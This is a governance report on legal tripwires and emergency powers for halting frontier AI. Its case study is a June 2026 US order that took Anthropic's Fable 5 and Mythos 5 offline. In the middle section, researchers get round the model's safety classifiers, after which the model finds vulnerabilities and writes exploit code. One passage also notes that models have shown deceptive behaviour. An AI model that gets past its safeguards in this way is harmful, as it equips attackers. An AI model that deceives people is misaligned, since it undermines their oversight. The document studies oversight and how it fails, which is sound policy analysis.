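# Designing Legitimate Tripwires for Sudden Intervention in Frontier AI Development

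## What a tripwire is, and what legitimacy asks of it

In AI governance, a tripwire is a rule fixed in advance that links a defined signal to a defined intervention. When a test result, incident or other observation reaches a stated threshold, a public authority may, or must, act at once against an AI system or the development of one. The systems at issue are frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. The usual intervention is a halt order, a binding order to stop or restrict the training, release or running of a model. Stock exchanges have similar rules that stop trading when prices move by a set amount. For frontier AI, tripwires exist mainly as proposals and companies' own policies, and the US order of June 2026 that took two models of the developer Anthropic offline was not based on one.

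### The parts of the rule

A rule for closing a bathing beach has all the parts of a tripwire on a small scale. Suppose a town council passes a bylaw requiring the health officer to close the beach whenever a water sample contains too many gut bacteria.

| Part | At the beach | For a frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | Bacteria in the weekly sample | A test result, an incident, a quantity of computing power, a forecast of harm |
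| Threshold | The count that closes the beach | The value of the signal that sets off the tripwire |
| Decider | The health officer | The oversight body: the public authority with power to order an intervention |
| Measure | No swimming; the sand and the café stay open | A halt order on training, release or running |
| Explanation | A notice at the gate the same day, giving the count | A legal duty to state the grounds, to named people, by a set time |
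| Expiry | The closure lapses after three days unless the officer renews it | A clause that ends the order on a set date unless someone renews it |
| Review | A hotel owner can ask a magistrate to look at the sample | A court or other independent body checks the order |
| Reopening | Two clean samples in a row | What the developer must show before it may resume |

The bylaw can go wrong in two ways. A dirty sample bottle may cause a false alarm that closes a clean beach, or the test may miss sewage that arrives the day after the sample, and people swim in it. The bylaw needs a justification because the council could instead trust the officer to decide each morning.

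### Why bind anyone in advance

One reason to set a threshold is speed, since an officer with a number to go by does not have to call a meeting. Chatham House, the London policy institute, studied the 2008 financial crisis, the WannaCry cyberattack and COVID-19 and concluded that the harm from a crisis often depends on how fast the response comes. Another reason is predictability, since a hotel owner who knows the threshold can press the town to repair its sewers in spring.

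The officer also has to withstand the phone calls that come on the hottest weekend of the year. The classic argument here comes from economics. In *Rules Rather than Discretion*, Kydland and Prescott (1977) showed that a government that picks the best action at every moment can end up worse off than one that follows a rule. In one of their examples, society would prefer that nobody built on a flood plain, but once the houses stand, the best course is to protect them with dams and levees. People foresee this, so they build. Economists call this problem time inconsistency, because the plan that is best beforehand is no longer best when the time comes to carry it out.

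The result does not depend on weak or ignorant officials. It holds even if everyone agrees on the social objective and policymakers know exactly what their actions will do. In the two-period version, π₁ and π₂ are the policies of each period, x₁ and x₂ are what people decide, and S is the shared objective. People look ahead, so x₁ depends on π₂ as well as π₁. A policymaker who waits until the second period treats x₁ as settled and chooses π₂ so that

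∂S/∂x₂ · ∂X₂/∂π₂ + ∂S/∂π₂ = 0,

where X₁ and X₂ are the functions that turn policies into decisions. The best plan made at the outset has to satisfy a longer condition:

∂S/∂x₂ · ∂X₂/∂π₂ + ∂S/∂π₂ + ∂X₁/∂π₂ · [∂S/∂x₁ + ∂S/∂x₂ · ∂X₂/∂x₁] = 0.

The extra term is the effect of tomorrow's policy on today's behaviour. A policymaker who decides late leaves it out because that behaviour has already happened. The two conditions agree only if people's early decisions do not respond to the policy they expect, or if their response does not affect S.

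An AI developer is in much the same position as the house-builder. How much it spends on safeguards this year depends partly on what it expects the oversight body to do next year if the safeguards are missing. By then the model may have millions of users, and the oversight body may think halting it is worse than tolerating their absence. A developer that expects this has less reason to spend on safeguards.

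Buol and Vaughan (2003), in *Rules vs. Discretion*, make the same case about banks. A supervisor may announce that it will close any bank whose capital falls below, say, 5 percent of its assets. But when a bank reaches that point, closing it is expensive and the supervisor is tempted to delay. Bankers who expect a delay let their capital run down. A trigger that forces the supervisor to act gives bankers a reason to maintain their capital. Since 1991, US banking law has required supervisors to respond when a bank falls below set capital ratios, while leaving them discretion above those ratios.

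Kydland and Prescott stress that economic planning is a game against rational people, not against nature. Their argument for fixed rules therefore supports tripwires that developers can anticipate and prepare for, but not tripwires for dangers that no developer could have foreseen or averted. For those dangers, the case for a fixed rule has to rest on speed and on the quality of decisions made under stress.

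An older story illustrates that second ground. Homer's Ulysses wanted to hear the Sirens, whose song lured sailors to their deaths, so he had his crew tie him to the mast and told them to ignore him if he begged for release. The political theorist Jon Elster made this a standard image of pre-commitment. According to his chapter *Ulysses Revisited* (2000), people bind themselves to guard against passion, changes in their preferences and time inconsistency. They do it by removing options, making them more expensive or delaying them, or by keeping themselves from knowing that they exist.

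Elster came to doubt that the image fits politics, though. In the *Preface and Acknowledgments* to the same book, Elster (2000) credits the change to the Norwegian historian Jens Arup Seip, who remarked that political actors set out to tie the hands of others and never their own. Elster finds this too stark but nearer the truth than the idea that constitutions are mainly acts of self-binding. He points out that Ulysses constrained others too, by stopping the rowers' ears with wax.

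The standard objection to such rules is that a rule written in advance may fit the event badly. Buol and Vaughan give the example of a river that almost never floods. If it does flood, a flat ban on relief, meant to discourage reckless building, leaves innocent victims with nothing. They conclude that discretion works better than rules when the environment is uncertain and people believe what the authorities announce. Frontier AI clearly meets the first condition, but the second is doubtful while oversight bodies have so little record of halting anything.

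A forum post, *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, describes a rule that someone might have written in 2020, under which development pauses if AI models show what looks like deceptive behaviour. It notes that models have since done this and nobody paused. This inadvertently supports both sides, because it could mean that people without a written rule relaxed the threshold, or that the 2020 rule would have stopped the industry over behaviour that turned out to be manageable. Expiry and review partly address this difficulty by limiting how long a badly fitting order can last.

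### Three senses of legitimacy

People can bind themselves without anyone's permission, but a legislature that writes a tripwire binds a regulator, several companies, their customers and later governments, few of whom asked for it. The rule therefore has to be legitimate as well as effective. Legitimacy covers three things, and a rule can have some of them without the others.

Legal validity means the body that issued the order had the power to issue it and stayed within that power. Fair procedure means those bound by the order learn the reasons for it, can respond to them before someone impartial, and get the same treatment as others in their position. Acceptance means they comply because they regard the order as rightful, even if they dislike it.

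A health officer who closes a beach under a bylaw, but hides the sample result and gives the hotel owner no way to appeal, has issued a valid order through a poor procedure. A residents' association could publish every sample and hear every objection, but its closure would still be void if it had no legal power to close the beach. An order can also be accepted without being valid. In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett propose that AI developers agree to stop work together when one of them finds a dangerous capability, and they name antitrust law as a main obstacle. Such a pause could be unlawful even if every company involved consented to it.

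Sound law and procedure also don't guarantee that people will cooperate. During the COVID-19 pandemic, low public trust and the spread of false information led people to resist emergency measures (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026, *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*).

Sudden action strains procedure most, because there is no time for a hearing before the order. A tripwire can allow part of that hearing to happen in advance. Developers, users and critics can argue about the signal and the threshold before an intervention is imminent, so that the only dispute left on the day is whether the event met the condition. This works only if the rule is public and the people it binds had a chance to contest it, so a secret threshold would provide only speed.

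Legitimacy also matters for reversal, which happens when a court, a legislature, a successor government or political pressure undoes an order or the power behind it. An order is not reversed if it expires on schedule or ends because the developer met the reopening condition. Some reversals are corrections, as when a magistrate reopens the beach after a second laboratory finds that the sample bottle was dirty, or a court strikes down an order issued without legal power. A mayor's decision to reopen the beach because the hotels complained, while the bacteria are still there, is not a correction.

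A rough way to tell these apart is to ask whether the evidence or the reading of the law has changed, or only the burden of keeping the halt in place. But that burden can be a good reason to lift a halt. If a halt unexpectedly disables hospital software, for example, lifting it may be right even though the signal that triggered it was real.

### How the idea entered AI policy

The tripwire came into AI policy chiefly as something for companies to adopt. Alaga and Schuett, writing at the Centre for the Governance of AI in September 2023, set out a scheme in five steps:

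1. Someone tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. A developer whose model fails pauses its training and release, along with work on similar models.
3. Other developers learn of the result and pause similar work.
4. The developers investigate the capability and put precautions in place.
5. Work resumes only when it meets set safety thresholds.

They described four versions of the scheme, from loosest to strictest. The first relies only on public pressure, the second on an agreement among developers, the third on a shared auditor, and the fourth on a law that requires both the tests and the pause. The fourth version is close to a public tripwire. They thought that a pause is so intrusive that it should be rare, but that a threshold set too high would let dangerous models through, and they left this dilemma unresolved.

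Anthropic published the first policy of this general type, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in the same month. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies promised to define thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable, to explain how they chose those thresholds, and in the extreme case not to develop or deploy the model at all.

Karnofsky (2024), in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, worked out the idea in detail as the "if-then commitment", a term taken from an earlier paper. If a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer delays its work if they are not. Karnofsky's example is a model that could coach a malicious person through making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. This person has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise. The model reaches the threshold when it gives them a substantial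 chance of success, for instance more than 10 percent. Because tests can only approximate this threshold, the safeguards should take effect somewhat before the model reaches it. Karnofsky thought regulators could eventually enforce such commitments and doubted that voluntary ones would hold against large commercial opportunities.

Karnofsky's follow-up, *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024), uses "tripwire" to mean only the capability, not the whole rule. To qualify, a capability should carry a real chance of a catastrophe costing society more than $100 billion, or a substantial chance of one costing more than $10 billion. The six candidates range from weapons advice to automating AI research. The sketch explicitly leaves out enforcement, transparency and accountability, so it covers the signal and the threshold but little of what makes an order legitimate.

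On 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped its policy commitment to pause if safeguards were not ready in time. Anthropic (2026) reported that capability levels set in advance were far more ambiguous in practice than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them did not establish that the risk was high either. Laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were out before the studies finished.

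Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports feeling enormous pressure to find that models fell short of the higher lines, because declaring a model over one of them would have obliged Anthropic to slow down or stop alone. Karnofsky led the rewriting of the policy, works for Anthropic and is married to its president, which is a reason for caution about his conclusion that the commitment had to be dropped. His admission about the pressure is easier to believe because it doesn't help the company.

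Outsiders disagreed about whether this was a correction. Commenters on the post replied that a promise its maker can rewrite at any time was never a commitment. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund started with a negative view but came to a more favourable one, because they preferred candour about constraints to a pledge the company would not keep. They also note that Anthropic lost trust because of the change.

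Only some of these problems carry over to a tripwire in public law. A company that pauses alone may fall behind, while a government can bind every developer in its jurisdiction, though not those abroad. A statute is also harder to rewrite than a company policy. But the tests would still be ambiguous, and whoever interprets them would still be under pressure, especially if the developer does its own testing.

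A month later, Wilkinson and colleagues called for governments to write such rules themselves. They hold that binding international agreement on AI is close to impossible at present, but that a crisis may open the way to it if the institutions are ready. They recommend, among other measures, that governments set up emergency powers over AI with trigger conditions defined in advance, "subject to democratic accountability". The powers would take effect automatically when the conditions occur. They would let authorities demand data quickly and temporarily restrict operations, within limits set by judges and under strict transparency. Chatham House adds that the aim is to act fast, not to create a regime of exception that escapes democratic control. The recommendation does not specify the conditions, their threshold values, or the criteria for ending a restriction.

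## A shutdown without a tripwire: Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14,409 on 2 June 2026, ten days before the US government issued the order that took Anthropic's two models offline. The executive order called for a voluntary framework for federal dealings with the developers of the most capable models. Under the framework, the government would have up to 30 days to review a model before its public release (Hayes, Jolson and colleagues, *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*). The executive order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing or preclearance. It also does not settle who may order a model halted, according to *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026).

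### From release to return

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went only to a small group of vetted partners for defensive work. Fable 5, the public version, came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect and block potentially harmful requests. The case for releasing it publicly depended on those safeguards.

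Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way round some of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports in general terms that the model identified several software vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit one. Amazon's chief executive reportedly passed the findings to the Treasury Secretary. Rasser's *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026) says the government's order came at the end of a 24-hour scramble.

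At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, inside or outside the United States. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees and took effect at once. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the letter did not demand a general shutdown. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

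On 26 June Lutnick wrote again, allowing a list of trusted partners to use Mythos 5 without a licence. Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the list covered more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day.

### Two accounts of the same bypass

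David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, gave the fullest version of the government's case, which *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises. According to Sacks, a partner that both sides trusted had demonstrated a grave bypass, and the administration asked Anthropic to fix it or pull the model. He said Anthropic refused, and the administration reluctantly imposed the export control as a last resort. He also said the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and accused the company of putting its consumer product ahead of safety.

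Most of Lutnick's known statements come from the end of the episode. In the letter of 26 June, he wrote of "significant progress" and said appropriate safeguards were in place for the trusted partners. When he lifted the controls, he said his office had worked closely with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". In return, Anthropic promised to search for and address security risks, contribute to standards for later models, and report malicious activity to the government, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*.

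Anthropic disputed the severity from the first evening. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company complained that the letter gave no specifics and that officials had given only verbal evidence. It called the bypass narrow and the vulnerabilities minor, already known, and discoverable with other public models. Testers inside and outside government had spent thousands of hours on Fable's safeguards without finding a universal bypass, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to everyone would halt essentially all new releases.

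After two weeks of testing, Anthropic reported that several less capable models, including some from other developers, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could reproduce the exploit code. By Anthropic's account, researchers at the Commerce Department's own Center for AI Standards and Innovation also agreed that the safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

The two accounts differ more about severity than about events, and each side left things out. On 12 June, Anthropic did not mention the exploit code, the detail closest to Sacks's talk of a cyber weapon. Neither of its statements mentions a request to withdraw Fable voluntarily, which Sacks described and Bove also reports, citing Politico. The government has not published a technical finding that would answer Anthropic's comparison with other models. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts sided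 with the company in an open letter, but Rasser found in late July that the technical details, and whether any third party had validated them, were still unclear.

Commerce did not officially publish the order either, but Bloomberg obtained the letter and printed it on 16 June. A reported concern that a China-linked group might access Mythos through the bypass comes from anonymous sources.

Two days after the leak, two Democratic and two Republican House members sent Lutnick twelve questions in the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked what tests the order was based on, whether unrestricted models had the same capability, whether Anthropic had had a chance to fix the problem, and what criteria would have to be met to lift the restriction. They offered to hear the answers in a classified session if necessary.

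### How an export rule became a halt order

Commerce used a power that Congress had written for goods and technology leaving the country. The legal chain has four links:

1. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department control exports for national security. Its Bureau of Industry and Security does so through the Export Administration Regulations.
2. Under those regulations the bureau can send a company an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice that it now needs a licence for a certain kind of export. The requirement binds immediately, with no public consultation.
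3. The regulations count some transfers inside the United States as exports. Under the deemed-export rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person on American soil counts as exporting it to that person's home country.
4. If letting someone use Fable 5 "releases" the model to them, then every foreign user needs a licence, wherever they are.

Commerce has fairly regularly used these letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China, but this one was unprecedented in breadth, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. Commerce relied on a regulation about military-intelligence uses in a defined set of countries, including China and Russia, but restricted foreign nationals of every country. It also cited a statutory power to place interim controls on emerging technology,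 and the House members asked whether it had followed the interagency and public notice process attached to that power.

The fourth link is the most doubtful. A developer can hand over a model's weights, which are the numbers that make up the model and let anyone with enough computing power run a copy. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, considers weights the clearest fit for export control. But Fable's weights stay on servers the company controls, and users send prompts and get answers back.

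Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains why access to a model is probably not a release. In 2016 the bureau explained that merely potential access to a technology does not count, because it does not reveal the technology. The bureau has also classed cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. Commerce could reply that users can extract a model's abilities by distillation, which means training another model on its answers to a huge number of questions. However, the deemed-export rule excludes object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though an engineer can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation is a weak reason to treat model access as a release.

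Rozenshtein offers Commerce another argument. The regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and some of a model's answers might qualify, such as help with a cyberattack. This argument justifies a ban on all foreign access only if the safeguards fail to stop such answers, and the two sides disputed whether they did. The letter also restricted the models themselves and did not mention individual outputs. In January, the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that existing law did not clearly cover it.

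Rozenshtein called the legal framework plausible on its face, but he wrote the day before Bloomberg printed the letter. The later Harvard essay examines the letter's text and finds the legal backing "novel and uncertain". Its reading deserves more weight, though only a court could have settled the question.

On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a company that had built its platform on Fable 5, sued the government in Washington and asked a judge to vacate the order. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026) reports that Legion argued Commerce had exceeded its authority under the export control statute and the law on emergency economic powers. Legion dropped the suit once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from the firm that represented it. The case ended without a ruling, so the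 next company to receive such a letter will face the same uncertainty.

### The episode against the parts of a tripwire

| Part | June 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Published signal | A bypass report prompted the order, but no public rule had made bypasses a ground for a halt | Absent |
| Threshold | No public standard for how serious a bypass had to be | Absent |
| Reasons | The letter cited legal provisions; Anthropic says it gave no specifics | Mostly absent |
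| Graded remedy | By the government's account, a request came before the order; the order then removed access for everyone, and access returned in stages | Partial |
| Appeal | Anthropic could apply for licences and a customer sued, but no court ruled | Weak |
| Reopening condition | None published in advance; the terms came out of negotiation | Absent |

The government did act quickly, and the danger may have been real. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, a highly critical piece, concedes that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. Keeping the technique secret is also easy to defend, because publishing a bypass would help attackers, but that defence applies only to the technique itself. Just Security suggests that Commerce could have issued public guidance on the nature of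 the threat, the steps that would remove it, and how likely it was that other models shared it.

The missing threshold damaged confidence in the order most, because without one nobody could check whether Anthropic was being treated the same as its rivals. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable abilities. The Pentagon had already labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and its head, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated the June order. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* concluded that it was hard to tell a safety decision from an attempt to crush a disliked company. Rasser's criticism applies whatever the motive. He argues that even with sound evidence, the government had no trusted way to test one technology company's claim about another or to choose a proportionate response.

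Anthropic has since begun drafting part of what was missing, together with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Their proposed scale rates a bypass on four criteria:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools;
- how many kinds of attack it helps with;
- how little effort it takes to use;
- how easily others could obtain it.

If Anthropic's tests are right, the Amazon bypass would rate low on the first. A scale like this could be used to set a threshold, but the proposal doesn't specify a score at which a government should step in. The company that drafted it had also just been subject to such an intervention.

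Officials also gave inconsistent accounts of what would end the halt. Sacks said the government had wanted the vulnerability fixed. Another official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government's own national security systems were hardened, as Transformer recounts. Anthropic could have met the first condition by fixing its classifier, but it had no way to harden federal computer systems. The order had no end date and would stay in force until a further letter changed or withdrew it, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*.

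Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests, and it made its commitments to the government. The classifier addressed the bypass for every user, American or foreign, so the repair had little to do with nationality, which had been the legal basis for the order.

This makes the lifting of the halt hard to classify. The safeguards had changed, which suggests that the halt ended because a problem had gone away. Several outlets instead attributed its end to industry criticism and fear that foreign rivals would gain ground. Outsiders could have judged between these explanations if a condition for reopening had been published on 12 June. Still, Perez credits the episode with a staged return that depended on evidence, which is almost entirely missing from current legal provisions for stopping AI.

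### What followed

On 26 June OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners, at the government's request but without an order. It said that such a process should not become "the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July. Perez attributes the government's leverage to voluntary testing agreements with the developers. The Center for American Progress argues that the government's treatment of Anthropic two weeks earlier had made the request hard to refuse, and calls the result licensing in all but name. The evidence that this treatment influenced OpenAI is mostly timing, but a company would have had good reason to fear the same treatment if it refused.

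Meanwhile the administration met the 1 August deadline for finishing the review framework that the executive order had called for, but would not disclose the contents, as Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others discussed the framework at the White House on 4 August and agreed to take part.

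The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act. In September it obtained 132 pages, which revealed very little (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed basic points that remained unknown, including which models it covers and who has access to it. The administration later declined to hand over key documents despite an agreement with Protect Democracy, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

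Companies that have seen the framework can prepare for it, which preserves some of the benefit of a rule known in advance. Their customers and the general public cannot prepare, and if the government halts another model, they will have no way to tell whether it followed its own framework.

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House. The companies promised robust internal controls, an independent external auditor to assess whether those controls work, and a board committee to evaluate the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said about ten people would oversee the effort, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). The signatories said it might make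 sense to turn the steps into law over time.

According to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, the White House announced no means of enforcement. None of the reported commitments sets a condition for stopping a model, which leaves that decision to the companies. OpenAI had made such a decision the day before the signing, when it halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns.

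## What the theory and law of emergency powers recommend

In June 2026 the Commerce Department responded to a sudden danger by using a power that Congress had written for another purpose. Governments have long improvised like this in wars and revolts, and lawyers have long argued about whether a constitution should provide for emergencies in advance. Emergency powers are legal powers, usable only in a crisis, that let a government do things ordinary law forbids. Most of the literature is about mass arrests and curfews, so some of its safeguards are stricter than an order to one company needs. But it addresses the same problem as a tripwire, which is how to let someone act before there is time for argument without letting them invent or prolong the emergency.

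### The Roman dictatorship and its heirs

In a crisis, the Senate of the Roman Republic could propose that the two consuls, the chief executives, appoint a dictator. A consul could not appoint himself, so calling a crisis meant handing power to someone else, and the consuls had good reason not to do it lightly. The dictator served a nonrenewable term of at most six months. He had vast military and police powers but depended on the Senate for money and could not start an offensive war. *The Emergency Constitution* (Ackerman, 2004) counts about ninety dictators in three hundred years, none of whom stayed past his term.

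Ackerman's account draws on *Constitutional Dictatorship* (1948), in which the American political scientist Clinton Rossiter compared Rome with emergency government in modern democracies. Rossiter ended with eleven conditions for using emergency powers. The main ones are that the crisis must make special powers indispensable, and that the people who will hold those powers must not decide when they begin or end. Arrangements for ending the powers must be in place from the start. No measure may go further than the crisis requires or outlast it, and those who used the powers must answer for what they did.

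These conditions are weak because nobody enforces them. The Roman limits held while aristocrats took turns in office and expected to be governed by one another. Sulla and later Caesar took dictatorships without the six-month limit, and because they had armies, no rule stopped them. Ackerman raises the more practical objection that modern states choose experienced politicians to lead them, so it would be odd to replace a leader like Churchill with a temporary dictator at the worst point of a crisis.

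John Ferejohn and Pasquale Pasquino's *The Law of the Exception* (2004) keeps the part of the Roman model that does transfer, in which one body declares an emergency and another exercises the powers. It also notes that established democracies now seldom invoke the emergency clauses of their constitutions. Legislatures instead delegate special powers through ordinary statutes, which often let the executive both declare the emergency and exercise the powers. Even when the roles are separate, the body that declares usually knows only what the executive tells it, and in a parliamentary system the cabinet normally controls the majority that is supposed to check it. In June 2026 there was hardly any separation, since the department that issued the order also approved the repair and lifted the controls.

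### Whether law can govern the exception

*Legal and Extralegal Emergencies* divides theories of emergency into two camps. Legalists want every response to a crisis to stay within the law, usually under special constraints, while extralegalists think a serious crisis calls for action outside the law.

The German jurist Carl Schmitt, who later joined the Nazi party, gave the most radical argument for the second view in *Political Theology* (1922). He argued that legal rules presuppose normal conditions. An extreme emergency departs from those conditions, so no rule can specify in advance what the emergency will be or what response it will require. At most, a constitution can name who will act. Someone must therefore decide both that an emergency exists and what to do about it, and for Schmitt that person is the true sovereign. Alexander Hamilton had made a related point in *The Federalist*,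 arguing that powers of national defence should have no fixed limit because nobody can foresee the variety of dangers.

Schmitt's premise doesn't fully support his conclusion. Even if nobody can describe the next crisis, a constitution can still fix who declares it, how long the powers last and what stays forbidden throughout. The Romans did this without defining an emergency. But the facts of a crisis are still hard to specify in advance, and a tripwire is an attempt to specify them, so Schmitt's premise is a bigger problem for tripwires than for most emergency constitutions.

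*Chaos and Rules* (Gross 2003) accepts that officials will sometimes act outside the law. It proposes that an official who thinks a crisis requires it may break the law openly and then ask the public to approve. Breaking the law remains risky because the official cannot know whether the public will ratify the act or punish it. The model also keeps emergency measures from becoming precedents. Justice Robert Jackson warned of this danger in *Korematsu v. United States* (1944), in which the Supreme Court upheld the wartime exclusion of Japanese Americans from the West Coast. He wrote that a court that approves such a measure leaves the principle lying about "like a loaded weapon".

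Ackerman replies that lawlessness may escalate once officials make a virtue of it, because they can stir up the panic that excuses them. Approval afterwards also does little to protect the people or companies harmed if they are few and unpopular. An AI developer could refuse an order if the official who issued it admits it has no legal force. Gross's demand for candour is still useful. In June 2026 an official following Gross would have said openly that export law did not clearly cover the case and asked Congress to ratify the order.

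Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, two American law professors, argue in *Accommodating Emergencies* (2003) and *Terror in the Balance* (2007) that courts and legislatures should defer to the executive in an emergency, because it has better information and can act quickly and secretly. In their view, judges who second-guess the executive cause delay without improving its decisions. They also doubt that governments systematically overreact out of panic, or that emergency powers accumulate from one crisis to the next.

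This view often describes what courts do accurately. *Not Such an Emergency* (2026), an essay on Canadian administrative law, calls reflexive deference the norm among common law courts. The view is weaker as advice, because an official who fails to prevent an attack may lose office, while one who halts a harmless model probably won't. The executive also has an information advantage partly because it decides what to share.

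David Dyzenhaus, a legal philosopher, argues in *The Constitution of Law* (2006) that officials must be able to justify their acts in law even in an emergency. Legislatures can help by creating institutions for this, such as tribunals that can examine secret evidence. He warns against legal black holes, where no law constrains the government. He thinks grey holes are worse, because their procedures are too weak to constrain anyone but still make arbitrary acts look lawful. Vermeule replies that grey holes are inevitable, because statutes have to use elastic words such as "reasonable", and judges who fear a catastrophe will stretch them.

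Vermeule may be right about the judges, but a legislature can still choose whether the procedure it writes has any content. In June 2026 Anthropic could apply for export licences, but nobody had published what it would have to show to get them, so the procedure was close to a grey hole.

### Ackerman's escalator

Bruce Ackerman, a Yale law professor writing after the attacks of September 11, proposed effective, legal emergency powers that begin only after an actual attack, expire quickly and become steadily harder to renew. He feared that each attack would cause a panic that left behind permanent repressive laws, though he did not think terrorism threatened the existence of Western states.

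| Stage | Length | Share needed to continue | Votes to continue, out of 100 | Votes enough to end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive acts alone | One week, or two at most if the legislature is not in session | None | None | None |
| First vote | Two or three months | Simple majority | 51 | 50 |
| Second vote | Two months | 60 percent | 60 | 41 |
| Third vote | Two months | 70 percent | 70 | 31 |
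| Every later vote | Two months | 80 percent | 80 | 21 |

If the legislature is in session and its first vote extends the emergency powers for two months, then a little over six months after the declaration the government needs 80 percent of the vote to keep them. The controls on Anthropic's models lasted 18 days, so under this timetable they would have needed one ordinary majority vote, by 19 June.

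The required majorities rise because a bare majority might get used to renewing. A governing party could also campaign on the emergency, which is harder when the party needs opposition votes to extend it. Ackerman expects the executive to use its powers more gently if it knows it will soon need those votes. Legislators who supported the early renewals can oppose later ones without looking weak.

A government might try to avoid the escalator's rising majorities by letting an emergency lapse and declaring a new one with a 50 percent vote. To prevent this, Ackerman proposes in a footnote that the majority needed for a new emergency should fall only gradually after the last one ends, on the same timetable by which it rose.

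An executive that needs its opponents' votes also has a reason to hide embarrassing facts. Opposition parties therefore get most of the seats on the oversight committees, and the majority chooses each chair from three opposition nominees. The committees see all documents immediately and decide how much to share more widely. They report to the legislature before every vote, in secret session if necessary. When the emergency is over, an opposition-led inquest has a year to publish its findings.

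Ackerman found partial precedents for his idea in Poland and South Africa. Poland's constitution allows an emergency of 90 days and one extension of 60, after which the emergency must end even if the danger continues. He considers this limit a mistake, because officials who still face a real danger will then act without legal authority. South Africa comes closer to his idea. Its parliament can approve an emergency for 21 days and extend it for up to three months by simple majority, and every later extension requires a 60 percent vote. But the African National Congress then held 266 of the 400 seats, so it could approve those extensions alone.

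A strict limit on one emergency power also does little good if a looser power is available, as South Africa later showed. When COVID-19 arrived in 2020, the government declared a "state of disaster" under an ordinary statute instead of using the constitutional emergency clause. The statute let a minister extend the restrictions month by month without a vote, and they lasted two years.

Laurence Tribe and Patrick Gudridge, also constitutional lawyers, replied within months in *The Anti-Emergency Constitution* (2004). They complain that Ackerman sets out the timetable in detail but leaves the powers vague. His main example is preventive detention, but surveillance and other measures might also be included, and it is unclear who would choose them or when. They also think he proposes the wrong kind of power. Preventing attacks depends on dull, continuous work such as collating information, which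 calls for narrow but constant authority, while his emergency regime grants sweeping powers that soon lapse.

A tripwire can avoid the complaint about vagueness, because the statute can name the measure and limit it to a particular model. The complaint about constant work applies directly to AI. An oversight body that gets its powers only in an emergency will start with no staff who know the models and no tests of its own. Rasser made this criticism of the government's position in June. Tribe and Gudridge's argument suggests giving the body permanent powers to inspect and test, and reserving the power to halt for rare cases.

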